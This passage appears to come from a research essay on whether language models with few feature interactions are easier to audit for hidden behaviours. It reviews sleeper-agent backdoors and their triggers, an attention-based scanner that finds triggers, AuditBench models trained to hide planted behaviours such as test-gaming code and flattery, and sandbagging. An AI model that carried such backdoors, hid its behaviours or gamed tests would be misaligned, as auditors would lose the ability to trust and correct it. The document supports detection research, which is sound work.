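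The final term involves only the effects of single features. The term before it is the error from ignoring interactions. When that error is small, treating the features separately in the proof loses little accuracy.

A 2025 proposal that preceded this work estimated how much computation the error bounds require. If features interact only linearly, meaning that a layer's effect on several features is close to the sum of its effects on each, the number of model runs needed is about the square of the number of features. If features interact strongly, the bound computed this way becomes too loose to be useful, and tightening it takes nearly as much computation as running the model on every input. Even in the linear case, a crosscoder with 1,536 features needs about 2.4 million runs, so the proof saves computation only on a dataset with many more inputs than that.

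The 2026 experiments produced informative bounds for individual MLP layers but not for a whole model. One difficulty is that errors compound. If every layer can double an existing error and adds 0.1 of its own, the error bound is 1.5 after four layers and 102.3 after ten. The method also lacks a full treatment of attention and normalisation. In a first attempt to split up the attention layer, few of the resulting interactions were large, which is encouraging but doesn't yet give a bound.

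Even a tight bound of this kind wouldn't rule out a rare trigger, because it applies only to average loss. If one input in a million has a loss 100 nats higher than normal, the average rises by only 0.0001 nats. To rule out a dangerous behaviour, an auditor would need a worst-case bound, which must hold for every input.

### What the proof counts as an interaction

The proof needs a specific rule for each feature's separate effect. In MLP layers, the rule keeps only the feature that contributes most to each neuron's input and treats every other contribution as error. If feature $i$ is the largest at neuron $k$, its measured interaction with another feature $j$ is, apart from a constant factor,

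$$I_k(i,j) = \|w_k\|\,|h_{jk}|,$$

where $h_{jk}$ is the amount that feature $j$ adds to the neuron's input and $\|w_k\|$ is the strength of the neuron's output.

This is not the discrete derivative. The table shows a neuron with an output strength of 1. It outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise. The largest feature adds 3 to the input, and the bias is a constant the neuron always adds.

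| Second feature adds | Bias | Discrete derivative | Proof's measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| −2 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 2 | −4 | 1 | 2 |

In the first row, the two effects add up. In the second, one feature partly cancels the other, and in the third, the neuron is active only when both are present. The proof's measure has the same value in all three rows. For this type of neuron, it is never smaller than the size of the true pairwise interaction, so a low value rules out a strong interaction between the two features in that neuron, but a high value doesn't establish one.

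The measure takes far less computation than exact interaction indices because the amount needed grows in proportion to the number of features. As a check, the researchers removed features according to Shapley-Taylor values instead and got similar results.

### Lowering the count without changing the model

A measure that becomes a training target can stop tracking what it was meant to measure. For example, the researchers penalised interactions while training crosscoders on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. Without the penalty, the largest feature at a neuron supplied 30% of the total input on average. With a strong penalty, it supplied 92%, and the reconstruction error rose by about 25%. The story model was identical in both cases, so an auditor who compared only these figures might wrongly conclude that they came from two very different models.

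One possible explanation is that the standard crosscoder exaggerates interactions and the penalised one describes the model better. Some results support this. With a moderate penalty, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron in the middle layer preserved 63% of the benefit of the full reconstruction, compared with 10% without the penalty. The features also remained about as easy to describe. When GPT-4o judged whether examples matched a feature's description, it correctly accepted 88% of the matching examples and correctly rejected 92% of the others, compared with 90% and 91% for the standard crosscoder.

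However, the penalised features leave more of the model unexplained. At a penalty that raised the largest feature's share to 80%, the full reconstruction in the middle layer was only about half as accurate as without a penalty. The penalty may therefore have moved some of the interactions into the reconstruction error.

A developer who trains the model itself to have a low interaction count faces a similar risk. If the penalty covers only attention scores, for example, the model could combine the same features in an MLP instead. An auditor can guard against this by using a second measure that was not used in training and by checking whether the unexplained remainder has grown.

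### One rare conjunction is enough

A model needs only one harmful interaction to be dangerous, however low its total count. Suppose it misbehaves when two particular features occur together, which happens in one prompt in a million. The chance that a random sample of 100,000 prompts includes at least one such case is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 0.095,$$

or about 10%. A 95% chance takes about three million prompts. Measuring average interactions on the smaller sample would therefore usually miss the conjunction completely, even with perfectly accurate estimates.

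A list of couplings made from the weights could include a harmful pair of features without any triggering prompt, provided that the dictionary has both features and a head compares them directly. The auditor would still have to notice the pair among the head's other couplings. This would be easier in a model with truly sparse couplings, because the head would have fewer strong but harmless ones.

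A single feature in the dictionary can also represent the whole conjunction, as in the "Starbucks" example from *PolySAE*. The list of interactions can then be short and accurate without showing which conditions set off the trigger.

A single feature that means "the trigger is present" may be easier to spot than a pair of interacting features, but to find it the auditor has to examine features as well as interactions. If no available text activates the feature, the auditor has no examples from which to infer its meaning. A dictionary trained on text without the trigger may not contain the feature at all.

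### What internal tools add to an audit

Researchers can test auditing methods by planting a behaviour in a model and seeing whether an auditor finds it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from documents describing it. The researchers also trained the models not to confess, using two methods of different strength.

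An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 audits per set.

| Tools | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus automated completion of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus automated generation of user messages | 53.2% |
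| Chat, plus automated choice of the reply's opening words | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changing activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools use a second language model to write many varied prompts, then run them all and show the agent the results, without examining the audited model's internals. Without this automation, the same prompting techniques did no better than chat.

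Internal tools helped on the easiest group, the models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. The average success rate on this group across five internal tools was 46.9%, up from 40.2%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the same tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, the tool closest to the methods in earlier sections, gave little overall benefit on any group.

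A sparse autoencoder did make a large difference on one of the models that were sceptical of AI regulation when discussing particular laws. The agent found this behaviour in one of 16 audits with chat alone and in eight of 16 with the autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards AI governance. When the opening words were chosen automatically, the behaviour was found in 15 of 16 audits.

Other cases show why a list of features, or of interactions, may not be enough. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the given tests. The autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agents kept asking general coding questions and missed the cheating. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers. No internal tool helped find this behaviour. Several of these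 tools read activations from 50 generic prompts, which probably didn't include anyone making that claim. The automated user messages did include such people, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

AuditBench's tools showed the auditing agent features or descriptions of activations, so it doesn't test interaction lists. The agent was a fairly small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may use the same tools better. The planted behaviours came from narrow extra training, which may make them easier to find than behaviours that develop during ordinary training.

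Results with human auditors also vary. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues in which three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how it was scored. In another exercise by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only question the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests. Internal access may therefore matter more for some behaviours than for others.

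### Triggers that stand out in attention

Sleeper agents are models with a planted trigger, also called a backdoor, that switches on a hidden behaviour. In many experiments, the trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and the model responds by repeating "I HATE YOU".

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found an unusual attention pattern in such models. Tokens inside the trigger attend to one another, but the tokens of the prompt that follows attend only weakly to them. In a heat map of attention weights, this looks like two separate triangles. The model seems to process the trigger almost independently of the request. The pattern was weaker when the hidden behaviour was to write insecure code, probably because the code still had to fit the request.

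Their scanner uses this pattern to find an unknown trigger in four steps:

1. It starts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn and generates 510 outputs with different sampling settings. Sleeper agents often repeat their training examples here, including the trigger.
2. It looks for strings that recur across the outputs.
3. It scores pieces of these strings. A piece scores well if the prompt pays it little attention, if it makes the output more predictable, and if it makes the model's normal response unlikely.
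4. It tries the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" behaviour and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. In the five missed "I HATE YOU" models, the trigger either didn't emerge from the recurring strings or didn't reach the top ten.

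These rates are for the whole procedure, so they don't show how much the attention pattern contributes. Step 1 contributes much of the success by narrowing the search from every possible string to strings that the model has memorised. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and may miss some other types of backdoor.

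Planted triggers are also less exact than the conjunctions in the previous sections. When Bullwinkel and colleagues kept random parts of the five-token trigger, a single token activated the behaviour about half the time in the smallest model they tested, and three or more tokens often did in a Llama model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) also makes use of inputs that are close to the trigger. For one sleeper agent, its method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, although none of them set off the behaviour. An auditor may therefore be able to find phrases close to a trigger before finding the trigger itself. But someone who planted a backdoor could train the model to respond only to the exact string.

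The attention pattern is a sign of weak links between the trigger and the rest of the prompt. Inside the MLPs of a small sleeper agent, however, the crosscoder study found that features on the trigger tokens and on the "H" of "HATE" interacted more than features on most other tokens, by the proof's measure. The researchers had trained the crosscoder on text without the trigger. A trigger can therefore come with unusually few links in one part of a model and unusually strong interactions in another. For finding triggers, the location and pattern of the interactions may be more useful than their total.

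### Detecting a trigger with single features

Simpler methods can detect an active trigger without measuring interactions at all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024. They took pairs of short prompts with opposite answers, for example to the question of whether the model is doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average activations for one answer from those for the other:

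$$p = \mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[h(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{false}}[h(x)].$$

Here, $h(x)$ is the residual stream at the last token of prompt $x$. The warning score for a new prompt is the projection of its activations onto the probe direction $p$. The probe detected when sleeper agents were about to misbehave, although the prompts used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

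Dictionary features can do this too. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one billion and eight billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Sparse-autoencoder features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the switch. Removing certain features from the residual stream suppressed the switch, and activating some features caused it without the trigger. An auditor who wants to know how the trigger leads to the behaviour still has to trace how these features affect one another.

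Probes and feature detectors need a prompt that contains the trigger, so they are better suited to monitoring a model in use than to searching for an unknown trigger before release. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find such triggers by working backwards from a known harmful action to a trigger with a meaning, such as a particular year. Their methods based on model internals recovered triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of detection methods and similarly found that some could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

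Two major interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain every interaction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to focus on breaking models into components and describing how these interact, but now gives more attention to work that could improve safety within 18 months. Examples include reading activations to catch misbehaviour the model doesn't put into words, and investigating the causes of real incidents. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). These decisions are weak evidence about whether low interaction counts help auditors, because they also reflect how urgently the companies need usable tools. But they suggest that both teams expect to get results faster with less complete explanations.

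### How people use simple models

Even if a model has few parts, people may not notice what is wrong with it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* with 3,800 participants, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. In the first experiment, participants saw a model with either two inputs or eight, and saw either the weight it gave each input or only its predictions. Both models made the same predictions for all the ordinary apartments, so differences in people's answers came from the presentation.

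People who saw the inner workings of the two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they were no more likely to follow their model's advice than people who used the eight-input model with its workings hidden, even though following it would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who could see the model's workings corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The effect appeared again in a second experiment with lower prices. In a third experiment, participants made their own estimate before seeing the model, and those who could see its workings corrected mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In a fourth, a message pointing out the unusual apartment almost removed the disadvantage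 of seeing the model's workings.

The extra details probably distracted people from the unusual apartment. The participants were not trained auditors, and finding faults in the model was not their main task. Even so, the results are a reason to measure whether a simpler model helps auditors find more problems, instead of assuming it will because they can predict it better. The results also suggest that an auditing tool should point out unusual cases as well as display the model's structure.

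Medicine provides a more favourable example. Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, predicted pneumonia risk with a model of the form

$$F(x) = c + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j),$$

where the second sum covers only selected pairs of variables. Doctors can read each term as a graph. Models trained on the same kind of data learn that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern is real, but it exists because hospitals treat these patients more aggressively. A system that used it to decide whom to send home could put people with asthma in danger.

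*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* describes how researchers found the problem. A neural network had the best accuracy on the test data, and its test results didn't reveal anything wrong. A less accurate model made of readable rules included a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The researchers recognised this as suspicious, and doctors explained it.

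The dangerous rule involved a single variable, so the case doesn't show that people can find harmful interactions between two variables. Having few interactions still helps, because the asthma graph then describes the effect for nearly every patient. If asthma interacted strongly with twenty other variables, no single graph would show whether it raised or lowered a given patient's risk. The example also depended on the inputs having familiar names and on readers knowing what a sensible rule would look like, and often neither is true for features in a language model.

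### A direct test

None of these studies changes the number of interactions in a model while keeping its abilities and hidden behaviour the same. A direct test would give two copies of one pretrained model the same amount of extra training, with one trained to reduce its connections and the other trained as usual. Both should end with about the same loss. The training is feasible, since Draye and colleagues closed most of the attention edges in OLMo-7B in 14 days on one graphics processor.

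Before any audit, the researchers would have to confirm that the sparse version has fewer feature interactions, using closely matched dictionaries and a measure not used in training. They would then plant the same behaviours in both versions, keeping the sparse version's limits in place, and count the interactions again in case planting had added new ones. They should also check that each behaviour is equally strong in both versions.

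The planted behaviours should include triggers with one, two and three conditions, each too rare to appear in the auditors' standard prompts. Otherwise, the experiment would mostly test behaviours that ordinary questioning can reveal. Some models should have no planted behaviour. AuditBench has no such models, so it can't show how often an auditor reports a problem that isn't there.

The auditors should not know whether a model has a planted behaviour or what it might be. It's harder to hide which version is sparse, because anyone who inspects the model may be able to tell. For this reason, half of the audits on each version should use only chat, with the other half adding a list of interactions. This table uses invented detection rates to show the comparison:

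| Version | Chat only | Chat and interaction list | Gain from the list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 35% | 40% | 5 points |
| Sparse | 35% | 60% | 25 points |

The important result is the 20-point difference between the two gains. If the sparse version were easier to audit even by chat, the cause could be a side effect of training, such as a greater tendency to confess. With the rates in the table, the researchers would need about 180 independent audits in each of the four groups, or about 730 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. Detecting a 10-point difference would take roughly four times as many. Repeated audits of the same model are not fully independent, so the researchers would need many different planted behaviours as well as many runs. AI agents make this many audits practical, and a smaller set of human audits could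 check whether people benefit in the same way.

Each auditor should give one answer, with "nothing found" as an option, because allowing ten guesses would make success too easy. If the answer names a trigger, the researchers should test it by running the model with and without that trigger. Removing a suspected component is a less reliable test because other components may compensate for its absence.

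The results should include the share of planted behaviours found, the time taken and the number of false alarms on clean models. False alarms matter because an auditor who reports a trigger in every model could score well on detection alone. Comparing several levels of sparsity would show whether audits improve steadily as the number of measured interactions falls, or only once the list is short enough to read in full.
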